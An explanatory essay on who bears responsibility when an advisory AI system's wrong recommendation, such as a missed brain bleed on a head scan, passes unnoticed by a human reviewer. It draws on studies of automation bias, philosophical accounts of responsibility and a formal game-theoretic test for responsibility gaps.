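# Who answers when an AI system gives wrong advice and the human reviewer misses it

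## How wrong AI advice passes a human check

Many AI systems in hospitals, banks, courts and law firms recommend a decision, which a person accepts or rejects before it takes effect. Such a system is an advisory AI, the person who checks it is the reviewer, and the arrangement is called human oversight. It rests on the hope that people and software make different mistakes, so that the reviewer catches the software's errors. Sometimes the reviewer misses an error and someone is harmed. Lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and regulators disagree about who should then answer for the harm, and often they have been asking different questions.

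In a hypothetical case, a patient arrives in a hospital emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. Software analyses the images and reports the scan as clear. A radiologist looks at the scan, agrees and signs the report. The patient goes home with a thin bleed inside the skull, which grows overnight and causes lasting damage.

The case is invented, but both errors in it are ordinary. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, followed three AI services through more than 15 months of routine use. The services missed 15 of 580, 11 of 238 and 19 of 283 scans with a bleed, or about 3 to 7 per cent. Radiologists also miss bleeds, sometimes more often than the software does. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* reports that, of 197 scans with a bleed taken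 after stroke treatment, AI software missed 8 and the routine radiology reports missed 16.

How often both miss the same bleed is harder to establish. Trainee radiologists in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* overlooked 12 bleeds, and the software flagged only six of those, so both missed the other six. A larger comparison, *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, covered 3,902 emergency scans that two radiologists and three algorithms had each assessed. The researchers re-examined only the 385 scans on which at least one of the five had reported a bleed. They did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that all five had assessed as clear, so the study could not detect a bleed that everyone overlooked. Hospitals face the same difficulty in daily work, since they lose the usual reason to look again when the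 software and the radiologist agree.

### Who stands behind the signed report

| Party | What they control | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the company that builds and supplies the software) | The training data, the threshold for flagging a bleed, the instructions for use | Error rates in its own tests; nothing about this patient |
| Deployer (the hospital that puts the software to use) | The purchase, the kinds of scan the software reads, any monitoring afterwards | How the software performs locally, if anyone keeps records |
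| Reviewer (the radiologist) | The report and the signature | This patient's images and the software's result, usually without its reasons |
| The reviewer's manager | Staffing, the number of scans per shift, the order of the queue | The workload; seldom any single scan |
| Patient | Very little, beyond coming back if symptoms get worse | The symptoms; perhaps not that software read the scan at all |

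The radiologist, the developer and the hospital each know and control different things. The radiologist makes the final decision on each scan but has almost no influence over how often the software errs. The developer can change the error rate for every hospital but will never see the patient. Only the hospital may be able to see a pattern of mistakes. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025), one administrator said that staff log every AI recommendation and whether clinicians followed it, and investigate both the software and its users when errors recur. Without such a log, each radiologist has to judge the software from the few cases they remember.

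### What "responsible" can mean

Two people who disagree about who is responsible for the missed bleed may both be right, because they may be using "responsible" in different senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several senses, using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose the bleed was faint, the software marked the scan as clear, and the manager's rota left the radiologist two minutes to read it. If these three conditions together were enough to make the radiologist overlook the bleed, but no two of them would have been, then all three are causes. The test does not rank causes, and a cause need not be a person, so the software's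 output and the rota both qualify.

Moral responsibility, which makes someone a fitting target of praise or blame, also requires control and knowledge on the usual account. The person must have been able in practice to act otherwise, and must have been able reasonably to foresee what would follow. Porter and colleagues exclude the software because it cannot choose to act differently. The radiologist seems to have had control, since they could have withheld the signature, but it is less certain that they had the required knowledge. If the developer knew that its product did badly on thin bleeds and never told the hospital, the developer may bear more moral responsibility than the radiologist.

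Accountability is a relation between two parties. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take their definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens: an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. The forum might be a regulator, a professional body or a court. The accountable actor need not have caused the harm directly. An institution may pick someone because of their rank or because they are able to give the explanation, which is how a medical director can end up answering for a scan that only the radiologist saw. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something narrower, namely deserving blame.)

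Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear some other legal consequence. In common-law countries, its most familiar basis is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The injured patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A claim can fail on causation even when the error is undisputed. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a commercial tool missed 11 bleeds. Two of those patients died in hospital, but one died of a stroke caused by a blocked vessel and the other of a complication of COVID-19. A party can also be liable without having done anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employee's negligence, and *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a party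 can be responsible in this way without having contributed to the harm.

People blame others by resenting them, accusing them, demanding an apology or calling for punishment. Cooper and colleagues, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, hold that a person deserves blame for causing harm through a faulty act. In practice, people often blame whoever they can see. A junior doctor who used AI to read chest X-rays told Nouis and colleagues that if the software wrongly recommended invasive tests, "patients might blame me, not the system".

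Each of these can apply to different people in a single case. Suppose the developer knew about the software's weakness with thin bleeds but didn't disclose it, and the manager had just doubled the number of scans per shift. The software's output, the heavier workload and the radiologist's signature all helped cause the harm. Much of the moral responsibility lies with the developer and the manager. A court orders the hospital to pay, the medical director explains the incident to the regulator, and the family blames the radiologist, whose name is on the report.

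### Three failures that share a name

The debate is older than today's AI systems. Helen Nissenbaum raised the problem in a 1996 essay on accountability in a computerised society, which Cooper and colleagues revisit for machine learning. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is about machines that learn, gave the field its best-known term. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses accidents at a nuclear plant, in an airliner and with self-driving cars to describe the human operators who take the blame.

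The term "responsibility gap" has since come to be used loosely. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) finds that writers apply it to machines that lack moral agency, to groups that are responsible although no single member is, and to decision procedures whose outcomes no individual is responsible for. With advisory AI, it helps to distinguish three situations because they need different remedies.

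Sometimes a patient is harmed and nobody is at fault. The developer may have tested the software carefully, the hospital may have monitored it, and the radiologist may have read the scan attentively, but the software failed in a way none of them could have foreseen, on a bleed few people would have spotted.

Sometimes many people are responsible for a harm and nobody can single one out. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) retells the standard example, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of earlier reports. Each failing might have been harmless without the others.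 The equivalent failings in the head-scan case would be a badly chosen threshold, a hospital that skipped local testing, an overfull rota and a hasty reading.

Sometimes the wrong person takes the blame. A radiologist, for example, faces a disciplinary hearing while nobody scrutinizes the people who controlled the conditions of the work. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone." This failure is the easiest to overlook because somebody has answered for the harm, so nothing seems to be missing from the outside.

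Fixing one of these problems can cause another. A rule that made the radiologist solely answerable for every report would end the problem of many hands, but it might blame the wrong person each time. A fund that paid patients without asking about fault would help where nobody is responsible, but the patient would still have no explanation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four gaps that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. In one of them, the "active responsibility" gap, no one is in a position to prevent the harm, so the gap exists before the patient is scanned.

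### What changes when the AI only advises

When an AI system acts alone, it is easy to see how an error could leave no one responsible. A pilot programme in Utah lets an AI agent process renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and a bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber. If such a system errs, no clinician made the decision. When AI only advises, a responsible person seems guaranteed because a clinician makes the decision. The radiologist, for example, had the authority to reject the software's reading but signed instead. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) states that the clinician's authority preserves accountability in advisory settings, while autonomy removes it by design.

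In their survey, 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs read four stories in which an AI agent issued a prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. They rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. In two of the stories the agent consulted nobody. In the other two it reported its confidence and referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with it, much as the radiologist agreed with the software. Respondents rated organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) as more responsible than individuals in all four stories. The margin was narrowest when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed anyway. Respondents rated the agreeing clinician's responsibility 0.16 points lower when the agent had been confident.

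So a human decision shifted some of the responsibility, though far from all of it. The respondents were judging their own profession, and most came from a single university hospital system. The stories also changed the referral and the disclosure of confidence together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. Support among the clinicians for letting AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval was 5 per cent or lower, yet their main fear in written comments was that they would be held liable for the AI's mistakes by default.

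US malpractice law holds physicians responsible whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful advice, according to *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026). *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Accountability came up in 27 of them, and 13 papers agreed that the clinician remains responsible, even where the AI improves performance. Some justified this by the present limits of AI, arguing that a professional should keep the decision if the software is unreliable or its output cannot be explained.

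Thirteen papers hold the clinician responsible, which is evidence that this is the default but not that it is fair or makes patients safer. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. Two papers in the review noted that responsibility stays with the clinician even though vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision. Only six papers proposed governance frameworks that set out roles and escalation routes, and six proposed recording when and how the AI had influenced a decision.

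Hospital staff seem both to accept and to doubt that clinicians should answer for wrong AI advice by default. Nouis and colleagues interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and developers at one NHS trust in the West Midlands. Of these, 28 said that clinicians should bear primary responsibility and 23 said that developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 must have said both. The two views are compatible, since primary responsibility need not be sole responsibility, but they don't settle how much each party should bear. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" The American Medical Association has proposed dividing responsibility among developer, hospital and clinician. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) cites this proposal alongside the principle that accountability depends on what each party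 can know and control.

By that principle, the radiologist's signature guarantees a name but not necessarily a responsible person. Responsibility depends on what the radiologist could know and do when signing, and there are reasons to doubt that this is enough. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can keep formal authority over a decision while the system redirects their attention and alters their confidence. The best-known form of this is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice or stop looking for errors. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, quoted in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, go further and argue that no one involved in AI-assisted care can "robustly fulfill the traditional conditions of moral accountability".

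Porter and colleagues propose a practical test for the guarantee. A duty is appropriate if it is clearly stated, suits its context, is achievable with the support available, and does not conflict with the person's other duties. "Check the software" has trouble meeting even the first condition. If it means reading every scan as though the software did not exist, the hospital saves little of the radiologist's time. If it means a quicker check, somebody has to say which errors that check will reliably catch, and whether they include a thin bleed on a scan already marked clear.

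## Why reviewers miss wrong advice

A reviewer can make patients safer and still miss most of the software's errors. In a hypothetical example, software reads 10,000 head scans, 500 of which show a bleed. It flags 475 of the bleeds and raises no false alarms. It marks the other 9,525 scans "clear", but 25 of them, or one in 381, show a bleed. A radiologist working alone would miss 50 of the 500 bleeds. With the software, the same radiologist confirms every correct flag and catches 10 of the 25 bleeds the software missed, or 40 per cent, so 15 go undetected.

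| Who reads the scans | Bleeds missed, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 50 |
| Software alone | 25 |
| Radiologist checking the software | 15 |
| Radiologist checking the software, if its misses were no harder to see than other bleeds and its verdict had no influence | 2 or 3 |

The hospital has good reason to keep the software, since the number of missed bleeds falls from 50 to 15. But the radiologist signed the reports for all 15, and nobody files a complaint about the bleeds that the software helped the radiologist catch.

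At 40 per cent, the radiologist found only 10 of the 25 bleeds, but someone who finds 90 per cent of bleeds alone should find 22 or 23. Either these bleeds are harder to see than most, or the word "clear" made the radiologist look less carefully, and the signed reports would look the same in both cases. The software's verdict caused two or three of the misses if the radiologist would have found only half of these bleeds unaided, and 12 or 13 if they would have found 90 per cent.

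Real software also raises false alarms. The three services in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* raised 153, 80 and 60, on 1,071 to 1,200 scans each. A radiologist who works with such a service gets regular practice in doubting its flags, but very little in doubting it when it reports no bleed.

### Counting the errors that advice causes

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). When software wrongly marks a scan as clear and the reviewer misses a bleed, the mistake has elements of both, since the reviewer accepted wrong advice and overlooked a problem the software had not flagged.

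Experimenters mostly count errors of commission. They usually look for decisions in which a person was right alone, received wrong advice and switched to the wrong answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with real software that was very accurate on about half the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for a DNA test. In 7 per cent of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone followed the software to a wrong answer. Some of these experts might have changed their answers even without the software, since people don't always judge the same image the same way twice.

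A rate like this depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. In the head-scan example, even 13 bleeds missed because of the software's influence would be only 0.13 per cent of the 10,000 readings. Counting only the decisions in which the person was right and the software was wrong gives a more informative rate.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 223 dermatologists each assessed 24 sets of skin images. They rated each lesion on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw an AI rating and could revise their own. The researchers made the AI wrong in five of the 24 cases and told the dermatologists that it was about 80 per cent accurate. After the advice, the dermatologists' accuracy rose from 67 to 70 per cent where the AI was right and fell from 51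 to 44 per cent where it was wrong. In 82 decisions, a dermatologist went from right to wrong after wrong advice. That is 1.5 per cent of all decisions, but 14 per cent of the 569 in which the dermatologist had been right and the AI wrong.

The same data show how easy it is to blame the advice for too much. After wrong advice, 625 final answers were wrong, but 543 of them had been wrong before the dermatologist saw the advice. (Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the 543 were undecided rather than mistaken.)

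In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with errors that the software made by itself. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2 per cent without AI and 91.7 per cent with it. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's in 93 of those, or about three-quarters. Only 12 of the 93 were new mistakes, because in the other 81 the same pathologist was also wrong without AI.

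Reviewers often seem to miss wrong advice because some cases are hard for both people and software. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, for example, the trainees and the software overlooked the same six bleeds. Four were small bleeds on the surface of the brain, and two were subdural bleeds, under the brain's outer lining, only 2 to 5 millimetres thick. Wrong advice may still matter in such cases, because a reviewer who agrees with the software lacks the usual reason to look again.

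### Seeing the answer first

A reviewer sees the AI system's advice, may form an independent view to compare it with, and then accepts or overrides it. The advice can influence the reviewer before they have a view of their own. Psychologists call the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives "anchoring".

A common measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice as a share of how far they could have moved:

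weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent tumour cells, sees the software's figure of 40 and settles on 30, the pathologist has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the software's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first estimate did, and that time pressure strengthened the software's influence.

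Moving halfway towards an adviser's figure is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as the person receiving the advice. But the person moves halfway towards bad figures too. Some decisions also have no middle option, such as a radiologist's decision about whether there is a bleed.

Much of the earlier evidence comes from mammography. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong prompts from older computer-aided detection systems made readers miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. In the best-known later experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced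 readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

These falls are far larger than the seven points among Küper's dermatologists. One possible reason is that the dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Another is that the mammogram readers chose among several categories of suspicion, which left more room for error. It's also unclear how much the falls depend on the advice coming from a machine. In an earlier X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it had that label.

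The best evidence that reviewers catch more wrong advice when they form their own view first comes from intensive care. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 physicians in a simulated ward. Each physician examined six patients with sepsis, chose drug doses, and only then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe ones, or 92 per cent counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion.

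That is much better than the 40 per cent in the head-scan example, but the task was also easier. The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time. No group saw the advice first, so the results don't show how much the prior plan contributed.

### Waiting for an error that rarely comes

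In the invented example, a radiologist who reads 40 head scans per shift would meet a wrong "clear" about once every ten shifts. If they caught 40 per cent of these errors, they would notice one about every 25 shifts. With errors noticed so rarely, it is reasonable for them to trust the software's "clear" results, but that trust makes the next error harder to catch.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are bad at monitoring automated systems, in this case industrial plants and aircraft. Much later writing on human oversight draws on it. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since "people can write down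 numbers without noticing what they are".

Reviewers may also lack the ability to check the advice. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. Bainbridge concluded that this gives the monitor "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't verify its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

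Bainbridge's third argument is that operators gradually lose the ability to control a process by hand once they stop doing it. Yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. Only the first generation of operators can rely on what they learned before automation. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

Not all of this applies to the radiologist. Reading a scan is an active task, unlike watching a dial that seldom moves, so the half-hour limit may not apply. The ability argument also seems too strong. In the invented example, the software misses 25 bleeds and the radiologist misses 50, but a less accurate checker can still catch some of the software's misses if the two miss different bleeds. The argument about skill is harder to dismiss, because a radiologist who trained before the software arrived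 has read many scans without it, while someone who trains with it from the start may not have.

In most experiments on wrong advice, the AI errs more often than it would in real use. It was wrong in about a fifth of the cases in Küper's study, and a third of the recommendations in Festor's study were unsafe. Guo's study of pathologists came closest to ordinary conditions, with one wrong prediction in 44 readings. Reviewers who see frequent errors have more reason to stay alert, so the results may overstate how often hospital reviewers catch them. On the other hand, no patient depended on the answers, so some participants may have tried less hard than they would at work.

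A hospital could mix in test scans that have known bleeds but are labeled as if the software had marked them clear. Bainbridge considered a similar remedy but thought that artificially raising the computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system.

### Comparing the verdict with the evidence

An all-clear is harder to check than a flag. If the software highlights a suspected bleed, the radiologist can go straight to that spot, but properly checking a report of no bleed means reading the whole scan.

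Checking an AI system's advice takes time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, which covers tools for detecting brain bleeds, includes a study that timed radiologists. The median reading time was 1 minute 5 seconds longer for scans on which the software had missed a bleed, and 1 minute 14 seconds longer for false alarms. An extra minute is a lot if the rota allows two minutes per scan. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit on half of their images to test the effect of time pressure. Under the limit, the experts did not switch from right to wrong answers more often, but they relied more on the software, and when its wrong advice did mislead them, their estimates were further from the truth.

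Explanations might help the reviewer compare, but their format seems to matter a great deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases with scans to 101 US radiologists. One group worked without AI. The others received diagnoses from GPT-4, an older language model, including any errors it had made. Some saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, some a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and some step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

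Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI. The bare diagnosis added 5.0 points and the ranked list 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the ranked list followed it 63 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. They followed it 25 to 31 per cent of the time with the bare diagnosis and 30 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting errors than the bare diagnosis did, and the list seems to have made them worse.

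These figures rest on few cases because GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same patients. GPT-4 also made more correct diagnoses in the step-by-step format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared.

Training alone is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors had error-free recommendations, and the other half had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants in both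 groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The average diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial shows how wrong advice affected scores compared with right advice, but not whether the doctors would have done better with none.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, instead changed what doctors saw on the screen. It again used six cases, three with deliberate errors, and 72 doctors who had training in AI. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that combined the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. This is encouraging, but the rating depends on the accuracy of those three models, and it would not help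 with an error that all the models share.

Reviewers may also fail to recheck the evidence when something looks wrong. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. They glanced at unsafe recommendations 37 per cent more often than at safe ones. But they did not spend more time on the AI's explanations or look more at the chart and the monitor. They had already examined the patient, so perhaps they saw no need to do it again, a reason that would not apply to a radiologist who has not yet formed a view.

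### Accepting or overriding

A reviewer who suspects an error still has to act on the suspicion, and accepting the advice usually takes less effort than rejecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. The report adds that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

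There is less evidence on pressure from colleagues. In one of each physician's six trials in the intensive-care simulation, the advice was unsafe and the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. The nurse succeeded 5 per cent of the time. But pressure from a bedside nurse is mild, and a radiologist may find it harder to resist a manager who wants scans read faster.

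Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Festor's physicians would have stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and US military cadets at West Point did so in 3.9 per cent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists corrected themselves in only 139 of the 1,384 decisions in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right.

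Such stubbornness would be harmful in the head-scan example. Suppose the radiologist reads every scan first, makes errors unrelated to the software's, and then changes their mind as rarely as the dermatologists did. They would miss about 49 of the 500 bleeds, against 50 when working alone. They would catch most of the software's errors but benefit very little from its help. A hospital that judged radiologists only by how many software errors they caught would prefer this arrangement to the one that misses 15 bleeds.

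Deference was higher than among the dermatologists in the mostly nursing sample of *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, which may account for some of the difference.

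Expertise seems to protect people from wrong advice, though not completely. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. But experience also makes people less willing to take good advice. More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and in Guo and colleagues' trial, junior pathologists gained 12.5 points from AI while senior ones gained 4.4.

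### Which causes the reviewer controls

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the conditions for effective oversight into human, technical and organisational factors, and use the detection of bleeds on head scans as one of their examples. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. Applied to the radiologist, the division looks roughly like this:

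| Cause of a missed error | What the radiologist can do | What the developer or hospital decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the verdict | Read the scan first, if the screen allows it | When the verdict appears |
| Rare errors | Stay alert, within human limits | Whether radiologists hear about past misses |
| Too little time | Slow down, or report the overload | Staffing and scans per shift |
| No evidence behind the verdict | Read the whole scan | What the software displays and which weaknesses the developer discloses |
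| Bleeds that are hard for both | Ask for a second opinion when in doubt | The threshold for a flag, and whether a second reader is available |
| Pressure to agree | Override anyway | How much work an override takes and how managers react to it |

Radiologists can do something about nearly every cause of missed errors, but much of what they can do depends on decisions other people have already made. They can slow down only if the queue can wait. They will ask for a second opinion only if they have some doubt, and a faint bleed on a scan the software has called clear may not raise any. However, no rota or screen design forces a radiologist to sign without opening the images.

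The threshold is the clearest example of a choice the radiologist doesn't control. Suppose the developer lowered it so that the software found ten more of the 25 bleeds but also raised 500 false alarms. At 1 minute 14 seconds each, the false alarms would add about ten hours of reading time per 10,000 scans. Someone has to decide whether finding those bleeds justifies the added time, and whether to hire more staff or spend less time on the other scans.

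## When a reviewer could have prevented the harm

A radiologist can almost always refuse to sign a report, but could have prevented the harm from a wrong one only if they had some reason to refuse it rather than the hundreds of correct ones.

### Control and knowledge

Moral responsibility usually requires both control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to know about: the act, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives. In its main example, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, but most philosophers think he loses it if his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he never read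 the warning sign above the button.

The radiologist is in a similar position, knowing that they are signing a report but not that it is false. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that leaves someone ignorant in this way a "benighting act". Glancing at a scan for ten seconds because the software marked it clear could be one.

Someone then has to decide whether the radiologist was to blame for the short look. Some philosophers think the radiologist was to blame only if the radiologist consciously believed at the time that a short look was wrong. Others think it is enough that the radiologist knew the software misses thin bleeds, even without thinking of it at the time. A reviewer who trusts the software out of habit may never consciously think that a short look is wrong, so the first view would excuse many such reviewers.

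*Don't blame me* (2026), which applies the usual conditions to people who oversee AI, recommends designing the screen so that reviewers understand the case and have a real chance to prevent a bad outcome. This may matter less where the human is there mainly to improve performance, but the organisation should still tell reviewers where their responsibility ends, so that they do not become scapegoats.

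### A test for "could have prevented"

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, base a precise test of responsibility on control. They model a decision as a tree in which one or more agents act at each branching point and every path ends in one of two outcomes, such as harm or no harm. An agent is counterfactually responsible for the outcome if, at some point on the path taken, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed the other outcome whatever everyone else did.

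To apply the test to a harm, one works backwards through the tree, first marking every ending without harm. One then marks each earlier point at which the agent has an action that leads only to marked points, whatever the others do, and repeats this step until no more points qualify. If the path that led to the harm passes through a marked point, the agent was responsible.

Naumov and Tao's first example is the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President authorises a launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and the missiles are not launched, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone. Outcomes for which nobody is responsible make up the procedure's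 responsibility gap. A procedure is gap-free if every outcome has at least one responsible agent.

A "dictator" here is an agent who at some point can guarantee either outcome. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can decide a question alone or hand it to a three-member committee that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee a result, so none is ever responsible. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides because the dean could have settled the question either way. An "elected dictatorship" is a procedure in which every path includes a point where someone is a dictator, though not necessarily the same person on each path.

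They prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure is gap-free if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship is gap-free because the dictator could have prevented whatever happened. For the converse, take the first point on a path at which anyone can guarantee an outcome, say safety. If that person does so, the path ends safely, and a gap-free procedure requires that someone could have guaranteed harm instead. Nobody could do so earlier, and nobody else can do so once this person has secured safety. If this person could not have guaranteed harm at that point either, the others can act so that the chance never arises. So this person must have been able to guarantee either outcome at that point, which makes them a dictator.

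The theorem covers only decisions with two outcomes, and Naumov and Tao give a counterexample with three. It also counts both good and bad outcomes, which is more than a hospital needs. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) ask only whether someone is responsible for each harmful outcome. This requires that someone was able to prevent each harm, but not that anyone was able to cause it.

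### The head scan as a tree

The head-scan case can be drawn as a small tree in which the software gives right or wrong advice and the radiologist then accepts or rejects it. Accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice causes harm. For example, if the software correctly finds no bleeding but the radiologist reports a bleed, the patient might have to stop taking a blood thinner they need.

Suppose first that the radiologist can tell right advice from wrong. The radiologist can then guarantee either outcome whatever the software does, which makes them a dictator on every path. They alone are responsible for any harm. Even if the software counts as an agent, it is not responsible, because the radiologist could still have caused harm by rejecting right advice.

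This result depends heavily on the radiologist's place in the sequence. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), a board and a governor each have a say in whether a man stays in prison, and whether the governor is responsible for keeping him there depends on the order in which they decide. The result also depends on the software only advising. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov 2026) models the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, as a sequence in which the human driver and the autopilot pass control back and forth. Both count as responsible because each had a chance to brake, whereas an AI that only advises has no comparable way to prevent the harm.

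Now suppose the radiologist cannot tell whether the advice is right. Naumov and Tao compare such situations to drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw with only the ends showing, and Bob pulls one. Bob could have pulled the winning straw, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for losing. Naumov and Tao therefore require that the agent also know which action works. That action must lead to the desired outcome in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the real one.

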